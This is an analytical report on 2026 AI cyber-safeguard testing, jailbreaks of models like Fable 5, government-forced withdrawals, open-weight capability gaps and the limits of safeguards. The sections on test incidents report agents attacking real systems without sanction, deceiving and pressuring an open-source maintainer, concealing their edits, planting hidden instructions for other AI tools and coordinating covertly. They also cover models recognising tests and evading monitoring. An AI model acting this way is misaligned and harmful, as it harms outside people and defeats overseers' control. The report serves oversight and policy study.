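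OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked, according to Digital Watch. The public test results therefore cover only an earlier version, which failed seriously. AISI later found universal jailbreaks in every round of its work on GPT-5.6, which suggests that the safeguard failure was not an isolated case.

AISI's testers are specialists, and developers give them help that an attacker wouldn't have, so these results don't measure how often ordinary criminals get past the safeguards. Such a test can prove that a weakness exists but can't rule one out.

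AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated Kimi K3's capabilities and concluded that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. For an open-weight model, capability tests matter far more than safeguard tests, because users can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to refuse less.

AISI has also measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the four-to-seven-month gap held for Astra, which came out in September 2026, an open-weight model of similar skill would appear between January and April 2027. Testing a closed model therefore also gives defenders a rough idea of what models that anyone can download will soon be able to do.

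AISI's published work on Astra instead examined whether the model attacks systems on its own initiative while doing a job. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack corrupts a component that other people's software depends on.

OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. In one, the company gave models very hard exploit problems and left a forbidden shortcut within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use the shortcut in 59.6% of cases, while Astra never did. Both findings can be true, since the two tests tempted the models in different ways. But the discrepancy is a good argument for outside testing, because anyone who read only OpenAI's results would have expected Astra to do better in AISI's simulations too.

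Astra may also have behaved better in some tests because it recognised them as tests. When OpenAI replayed coding tasks from its own staff, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of such recognition in 8.83% of cases, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.75% in the original traffic. OpenAI accepts that this limits what it can conclude from its alignment results.

### Testing the model or the finished assistant

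All these tests examined a model, sometimes with a developer's filters in place. A Copilot customer uses that model inside a product with its own tools, permissions and settings, each of which can change the result.

Settings can have the largest effect. Changing Astra's access level raised its exploit-writing from 2.4% to 92% with the same underlying model. A test of the standard version would badly underestimate what someone could do with a stolen account that had looser settings.

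With Astra, OpenAI introduced a system that watches customers' agents for signs that they are exceeding their instructions, and it can pause or end a conversation. What the system can do depends on which programming interface the product uses. For some requests, OpenAI can send the customer an alert but can't link the requests into a single job or stop the agent automatically. The system doesn't run at all on an older interface, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. Two coding assistants built on the same model could therefore differ in whether OpenAI can halt a runaway agent, and a test of the model alone would not reveal the difference.

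When Fable 5 blocks a request, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, responds instead. A tester who recorded the block as a success and stopped there would miss that response.

An assistant's permissions determine how much damage a successful attack can do. In OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden-instruction attacks, up from 96.23% for the earlier model. At those rates, about two of every 1,000 attacks would succeed, instead of about 38. With the same model score, those two could affect one repository in GitHub's cloud agent but expose everything in the user's mailbox and shared files in Cowork.

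A finished product can also be safer than its model. For example, GitHub's cloud agent can't merge its own code, however badly the model behaves. So a test of the model alone may overstate or understate the product's risk, and there is no way to tell which without testing the product.

Testing every version of a product would be impractical. GitHub offers GPT-6.2 Astra in ten places, and just three on-or-off settings in each would make 80 combinations for that one model. Testers could reasonably start with the default settings and the loosest ones a customer can choose.

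Some published tests come close to this. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 of its own staff's tasks in Codex and found about half as many serious signs of misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex is a real coding product, but the developer ran this test itself, and it looked more for agents that overstep than for users who attack others. In July 2025, AISI and partner institutes in other countries tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity threats, though mainly to improve testing methods.

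AISI's public list of its work mentions neither GitHub Copilot nor Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft runs both products and has agreements with NIST and AISI under which they could be tested, but NIST described its agreement in terms of models, and AISI's summary of its partnership doesn't mention either assistant. If a government has tested how useful an embedded assistant is to attackers, the result is not easy to find.

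Marcus Fowler, who runs the federal arm of the security company Darktrace, made a similar point about the June order. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Fowler argues that attention has to extend beyond development and testing to how organisations deploy AI. Darktrace sells security to such organisations, but the examples above support Fowler's argument.

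### When test agents attacked real systems

Capability tests can themselves be dangerous because testers give a skilled model a hacking task and turn off its filters. In summer 2026, several of these tests reached real people and companies.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) is the fullest public account of a government case. In late July, AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

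In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

The agents also planted hidden instructions where other people's AI coding tools might read and follow them, and tried to get strangers or their tools to run files the agents had sent. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but admitted that some cases had come close and that preventing harm had depended on alert humans.

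AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need the instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also implied that the task couldn't be solved within the rules. That mistake can't fully explain the agents' behavior, because they also overstepped in some correctly configured runs.

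The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and no system was monitoring the evaluation as it ran. AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

Some private tests led to real attacks. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed four cases between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into outside systems. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

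A mistake by one contractor could affect several developers. Irregular, a testing company, explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it invented a company name for one exercise without realising that the name matched a real internet domain. Johnson, a reporter for CyberScoop, quotes one AI company as saying, in an account of its own incident, that Irregular had told it of related incidents at other labs that used the same test environment.

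An agent in a test can't reliably tell a fictional target from a real one, so the network has to keep it away from real targets. In April, AISI saw an early sign that its isolation was imperfect. It placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sealed environment, and despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the organisation running the test and one of the human operators.

The testers have since changed their methods:

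- **AISI** now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that a task has a legitimate solution. An update on 1 October described security changes already in place and the work that remained.
- **OpenAI** tightened the isolation of its riskier research and now monitors all tool use by Astra-based models inside the company. It paused work that did not meet the new rules. In August, OpenAI also promised to recommend security controls to outside testers.
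- **Irregular** added safeguards to the environment involved, and tested Astra without access to the public internet.

OpenAI also ran ExploitGym on Astra with an updated version that keeps the model offline throughout, partly to reduce the chance of an escape.

Stricter isolation makes tests less realistic. A real attacker can search the web and download tools, so a model tested offline may score lower than it would if an attacker were using it. Testers can restore some realism by copying useful tools and documents into the sealed network, but they can't easily reproduce the people an attacker would try to deceive. The behavior of AISI's agents in July showed that testers now need to measure this kind of deception too.

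## How do test findings change a release?

A developer that gets a worrying test result can add a filter, limit who can use the model, postpone the release or withdraw the model. All four happened within three months in 2026. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, and then asked OpenAI to restrict the first release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI later slowed down GPT-6 Astra on its own initiative.

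### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes weeks of work with the US government, UK AISI and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had warned the government of the launch date several times and heard no objection.

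Anthropic released Fable on 9 June, alongside Mythos 5, which went only to vetted defenders. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's protections and told Anthropic. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells access to Claude through its cloud.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on Thursday during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of every leading model, not just Anthropic's, were a concern. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

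On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed.

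US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

GitHub suspended Fable 5 in every version of Copilot that day. The other Claude models, including Opus 4.8, stayed in the menu.

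Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to provide only Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than the version that came back later, but the government knew who would be using it.

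Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique Amazon had reported, and CAISI tested the safeguards again. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned to Anthropic's own products the next day, but customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud were still waiting and were promised access as soon as possible.

### What the two sides disputed

Officials believed the jailbreak gave users access to parts of Mythos that threatened national security. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

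Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. On 12 June, it described a request to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which turned up a few simple, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, it also reported the demonstration exploit described earlier and its finding that weaker models could match these results.

That comparison is good evidence that an attacker would have gained little from the results in the report, but it doesn't prove that the technique couldn't have unlocked anything more dangerous. Anthropic says the technique reached only into the safety margin. But an official could reasonably have worried that a filter that failed on an easy request might also fail on a harder one. To settle this, someone would have to try the same technique on requests that only Fable could fulfil. If CAISI did this, it has not published the results.

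SC Media reported that more than 100 security specialists had sided with Anthropic and signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. One signatory, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had read the Amazon report because Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask and that the government's response seemed out of proportion. Her view is better informed than most comment on the case, but other specialists could not check the report she relied on. The signatories' broader complaint, that defenders had lost a useful tool, does not depend on the report.

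The government may have had reasons for the order besides the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had been giving more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. That would help explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, whose users didn't need a jailbreak, and why it restricted foreigners instead of demanding better filters.

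Outsiders still can't check most of the technical evidence. *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* (2026) notes that Amazon's paper was not public.

| Evidence | Is it public? | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's report | No | Only what Anthropic, Moussouris and unnamed officials have described |
| Lutnick's letter of 12 June | Yes, Bloomberg published it | The legal grounds, but not the details of the security concern |
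| Anthropic's tests of weaker models | In summary | Which models matched Fable, but not the prompts or the code |
| The new classifier's block rate | One figure | It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases |
| CAISI's retest | No | Anthropic's statement that CAISI's researchers consider the safeguards "extraordinarily strong" |

The figure of over 99% applies only to the technique Amazon reported, which Anthropic had trained the classifier to catch. It does not measure how often the classifier stops other jailbreaks.

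Anthropic's account suggests that CAISI's researchers thought highly of both the old safeguards and the new ones. If the old ones were already that strong, the retest does little to explain why the government acted or what changed its mind. Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address access by foreign nationals, which was the formal subject of the order.

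For future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to the models and their safeguards, and to assign staff to help the testers. It said it would tell officials about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes.

### GPT-5.6: a limit by request

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when it announced the model on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI says that it began with a small group of partners because the government asked it to, and that it told the government about their participation. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved each of about 20 companies and that OpenAI had not expected such strict limits.

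No published test result explains the request. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical. In trials on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI warned that benchmarks can't cover every way people might use a model, and gave that uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. It also objected to making government-controlled access the norm, arguing that this keeps the best tools from defenders.

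CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that companies need no permission and decide for themselves when to release a model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company had made "many changes" after talking to the administration, but does not list them.

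Even if the official was right about the law, a request is harder to refuse when the government has just forced a rival to withdraw its best model in one evening. A source told Axios in June that the Anthropic order was in practice a licensing regime, because companies would not want to defy the White House.

### Astra: OpenAI's own delay

OpenAI slowed Astra because of its own findings and a security incident. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped certain training for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. On 7 August, it warned that Astra might be Critical and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules.

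OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 18 August, many Astra training and testing jobs were still waiting to move to better-protected systems. The company's largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra, was also still on hold, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August. Monitoring the better-protected systems took about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

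On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it improved its protections. Two days later, it released the model, first to a limited set of organisations in its vetted-access programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Paying ChatGPT users and companies that build on the model were to get access within days.

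OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra had more control over its written reasoning. OpenAI released Astra anyway because other tests had found it less likely to break safety rules. That judgement is open to dispute, but OpenAI at least published the unfavourable result along with the model.

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
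|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted the restriction | A jailbreak report after release | A government request before release | OpenAI's own tests and a security incident |
| Who decided | The Commerce Department | OpenAI, at the government's request | OpenAI |
| Who had access meanwhile | No Fable customers | About 20 companies | No public customers |
| How long it lasted | 18 days | 13 days | Unknown, as OpenAI gave no original release date |
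| Known changes | A stricter classifier | "Many changes", not listed | More refusal training, tighter security and wider monitoring |

OpenAI had defined Critical in writing years before Astra, so outsiders could at least ask whether the model met the definition. No public rule specified how severe a jailbreak had to be before the government withdrew a model, and Anthropic and its partners drafted their severity scale partly to fill that gap.

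### What a platform operator has to prepare for

GitHub offered Fable 5 for three days before having to remove it. Copilot users could switch to another model in the menu, but a product built on Fable alone would have stopped working on a Friday night.

An operator first has to know where it uses the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to check routing rules, internal tools and test systems as well as the main product. The guide also mentions aliases, names that can point to whichever model a company currently uses. An alias for the newest model can move a product onto Fable without anyone deciding to, and the product then fails when Fable becomes unavailable.

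An operator needs to have a substitute model ready beforehand. Between 26 and 30 June, the newest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI were unavailable to almost everyone, so an operator planning to replace one with the other could not have done so. Both companies' older models still worked. A model that has been on the market for several months is therefore a safer substitute, ideally one from a second developer in case the problem affects all of the first developer's products.

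Greenberg Traurig warns that a company may have to check its data rules and promises to customers before it switches models. In Copilot, for example, Anthropic stored prompts to Fable but not to Opus 4.8. Moving a customer from Fable to Opus would have been easy to justify on privacy grounds, but automatically moving one from Opus to Fable might have broken a contract. The firm also recommends recording when access stopped and which model took over. A programmer at the invoicing firm could use that record to find which code to check if the substitute turned out to be worse at handling dates.

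Filters can change just as suddenly. Anthropic announced a stricter classifier for Fable on 30 June and put it into use the next day. The new filter runs on the developer's side, so the operator can't keep using the old one. Any measurements the operator made in the first three days were already out of date.

An operator can detect such changes by running the same harmless jobs every day. Suppose it runs 200 ordinary coding tasks, and the filter usually sends four of them to the weaker model. If that number rises to 20 one day, the developer has probably changed something, and the operator can warn its customers before they complain.

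Operators should also save an agent's work as it goes, so that a person or another model can more easily finish an interrupted task. If OpenAI's monitoring interrupts an Astra task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in a product that uses OpenAI's API, the task may stop.

The hardest requirement to meet would be serving some nationalities and not others. An operator may know a customer's email address and billing country, but neither proves the nationality of the person typing. The same problem applies to people who use the model indirectly, such as a foreign contractor whose company runs its own tool on top of it. Anthropic had to cut off access for everyone, even though it knew its customers better than most operators know their users' employees.

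### Who can hold a model back?

A platform operator could lose a model through several legal routes, some of which exist only as proposals.

| Power | Could it block a release? | Does it reach the platform operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing agreements and the June order | No, although the government can apply pressure | Only if the operator takes part, as Microsoft does |
| US export controls | Yes, and they can force a withdrawal, but their use on AI models is legally doubtful | Through the loss of the model, and perhaps directly |
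| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes | Mainly through the loss of the model |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Yes, because release would require approval | Mainly through the loss of the model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Yes | Mainly through the loss of the model |
| EU AI Act | It requires no advance approval, but the European Commission can seek a restriction, withdrawal or recall | Mainly through the loss of the model, unless the operator modifies it substantially |

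**Export controls.** The Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence ten days after President Trump signed an order ruling out mandatory licensing of AI models. It relied on existing export law. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), one ground was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other was a rule meant to keep products away from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

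The second ground fits poorly with an order that covered foreigners from every country, including US allies. More fundamentally, using a model over the internet may not count as an export. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if the customer received no underlying technology or source code. Congress is also considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not have that power now.

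According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce Department might respond that access to a model gives away the technology itself, because a foreign company could ask the model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as a deemed export under the rules, even though a skilled person can reverse-engineer its source code.

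An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's analysis, treats the outcome as a truce that ended the immediate crisis without settling whether Commerce had the authority to impose the controls.

If the government's theory is right, it could also apply to platform operators. Mayer Brown warns that any company selling AI-driven cloud products might need licences for foreign customers, especially if its tools find software vulnerabilities. Coding assistants fit that description fairly well. But the firm also suggests a narrower reading, in which Commerce was concerned only about these models' ability to help with attacks.

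Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan House bill in July. That version would have required large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, noted that it would also have overridden new state laws on several of the same subjects. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place but sets no binding federal safety standards.

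Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set the strictest pre-release rule by requiring government approval for advanced models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That liability would suit a case like the Hugging Face break-in better than one in which a customer deliberately uses a model to attack someone. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, far too late for a model like Fable 5.

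All three proposals focus mainly on companies that develop frontier models. Google would be covered as a developer even when it also runs the product. A platform operator that only buys models would have less to do, but it could still lose access to a model because of a regulator's decision about another company.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

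The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties don't include getting permission before release. But under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

These duties fall on the model's provider, normally the developer. A platform operator can become a provider if it modifies a model substantially. Adding a chat window, tools and content filters, as coding assistants usually do, probably would not count. But an operator that hosts an open-weight model and retrains it heavily might have to do the testing and incident reporting itself.

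## Do these safeguards reduce attacks overall?

Filters, bans and vetting can keep an attacker away from one company's model, but a determined attacker can download an open-weight model, sign up with a less careful developer or go back to ordinary hacking tools. If most blocked attackers do one of these things, the safeguards mainly inconvenience honest users.

Attackers blocked by one assistant can turn to another company's model, an open-weight model, or conventional hacking tools. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that attackers might be able to misuse any frontier model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Far.ai, a nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks that got past the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can still repair their filters, but the maker of an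 open-weight model can't fix copies that attackers have already downloaded. The espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025 did much of its work with free hacking tools that existed before the model.

One argument for safeguards is that the best closed models are some months ahead of anything an attacker can download. Safeguards on those models give vetted defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have comparable models. Anthropic gave this reason for restricting Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing in April 2026. The argument depends on how long the lead lasts and how much defenders fix before it ends.

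### How far behind are open-weight models?

Evaluators usually estimate the gap by finding when closed models first performed as well as a new open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used short tasks and simulated networks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index of cyber ability from the research group Epoch AI. Lyptus Research based its estimate on 291 tasks, according to The Decoder. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) added results from three new simulated networks with stronger defences.

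| Source | Open-weight model | Closed models it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Open models in general | Not specified | About 5.7 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks; Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights published in November 2026) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |

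The estimates agree fairly well, considering how much the tests differ. But a gap in months can hide a large difference at one step of an attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) compared that open-weight model with the strongest American ones. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached 28.5. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. An attacker who switched to Kimi K3 that month would have lost help with one of the hardest parts of an attack.

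That loss didn't last long. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could build complete exploits on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Irregular also found the model capable. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten attacks in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, so it probably kept a clear lead, though the two sets of attacks may differ.

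The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro then matched the hacking ability of Mythos 5, which Anthropic still reserves for vetted organisations. Kimi refused none of AISI's tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42 to run (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Restrictions on Mythos 5 therefore deny attackers much less than they did in June, though those on Astra and Mythos 5.2 still block access to capabilities that attackers can't get from a downloadable model.

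### An illustrative estimate

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the effect of safeguards depends on whether blocked attackers switch to something else. Suppose attackers who use AI carry out 1,000 attacks a year, and 40% of those attackers rely on protected assistants. Safeguards block 90% of that group. Of the blocked attackers, 70% switch to something else that works just as well, and the rest give up.

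If every attacker is equally active, the attackers who rely on protected assistants account for 400 attacks. Safeguards block the people behind 360 of these, but 252 go ahead by other means. The remaining 108 don't happen, so attacks by AI-using attackers fall by about 11%:

0.40 × 0.90 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.108

| Change to one input | Fall in attacks by AI-using attackers |
|---|---|
| No change | 10.8% |
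| Safeguards block 100% instead of 90% | 12.0% |
| 20% of attackers rely on protected assistants instead of 40% | 5.4% |
| 95% of blocked attackers switch without loss instead of 70% | 1.8% |
| 30% of blocked attackers switch without loss instead of 70% | 25.2% |

In this example, even a perfect filter would prevent only 12 more attacks per 1,000. Most of the benefit depends on whether attackers can switch to another tool, which a single developer can't control.

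The number of attackers, the share that safeguards block, and the share that switch to other tools are all unknown. Developers can count the accounts they ban, but not the attackers who never use their models. A filter's score on test examples doesn't show how many attackers it stops, because a real attacker can rephrase a request or open another account. The rate of switching is the hardest to estimate, because a developer can't track an attacker who moves to another company's model or to one running on a private computer.

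The switching rate should be lowest just after a closed model improves sharply, and rise as open-weight models catch up. Many attackers would switch to another tool but be less effective. If the people behind the 108 prevented attacks instead carried on at half their former rate with a weaker tool, attacks overall would fall by 5.4%.

The calculation also gives every attack equal weight. Safeguards that stopped only a few attacks could still be worthwhile if one of those attacks would have shut down a hospital or a power grid.

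### What defenders have done with the head start

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives a later total of at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities, found between April and July. Anthropic expects the true figure to be much higher because only some partners answered its survey.

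OpenAI has a similar tool, Aardvark, which searches code for flaws and proposes fixes. By December 2025, OpenAI was testing it privately and said Aardvark had already found new flaws in open-source software.

A flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. In its May report, Anthropic estimated that it had disclosed 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It was still early in the usual 90-day period before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic thought its count left out some fixes. But maintainers, many of them volunteers, were also overwhelmed. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports.

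The backlog has since grown. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source projects. On 2 November, the ledger listed 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since 8 September.

Those figures probably understate how much has been patched. An earlier VulnCheck analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), noted that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes when its ledger listed 202. Even the higher number was less than 2% of the 26,153 findings as of September, when GLM-5.3 was already available. For open-source software, then, the first head start ended with most of the findings unfixed.

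However, many of the findings may not matter much. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells information about which flaws matter most, but curl's maintainers had no obvious reason to dismiss real flaws in their own software.

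In June, the security writer Schneier objected in a short post, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it wouldn't explain. Anthropic has since released more data, but outsiders still can't check most of what its partners found in their own products.

Companies seem to fix their own code faster than open-source projects do. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a tool that searches a company's code and suggests repairs, used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they didn't have to go through an outside maintainer. The head start may therefore have done more for large software companies than for the open-source components their products depend on.

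A published fix can help attackers until users install it. In a controlled test described in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), GLM-5.3 studied Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It built working exploits for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Firefox has over 200 million users, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). An attacker would still have to get a victim to visit a malicious page, but defenders who find a flaw first can lose their advantage before the fix reaches users.

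### What blocking costs defenders

Defenders can't use a head start if the filters stop them too. OpenAI accepts that no system can completely prevent misuse without severely affecting defensive work. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on 50 simulated attack tasks at different levels of access, and The Hacker News reported the results:

| Access | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|
| No vetting | 50 of 50 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 |
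| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 |

With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards. A security team without that access would have had no help with those tasks, even to test its own network. Even if Anthropic meets its two-week target for Red Team decisions, the wait would use up about a tenth of a five-month lead.

Some defenders will turn to open-weight models for the same reasons as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Next Web. AISI notes that users can also depend on open-weight models because the provider can't change or withdraw them. That would appeal to a security team that lost Fable 5 overnight in June. If many defenders switch while attackers keep looking for ways around the filters, the safeguards could leave the people best placed to use the strongest models well working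 without them.

Anthropic's test counts blocked tasks, which only roughly measures how much the safeguards hinder security teams. A better measure would be how many hours those teams lose, or how many flaws they leave unfixed, because a model refused to help.

### Why the effect on real attacks is hard to measure

The published counts of bans, blocked requests and exploited flaws don't show how many attacks the safeguards prevented. When an assistant refuses a request, its developer can't tell whether the person gave up on the attack or switched to another tool. A company investigating a break-in can see what happened on its network but often can't tell which model, if any, the intruder used.

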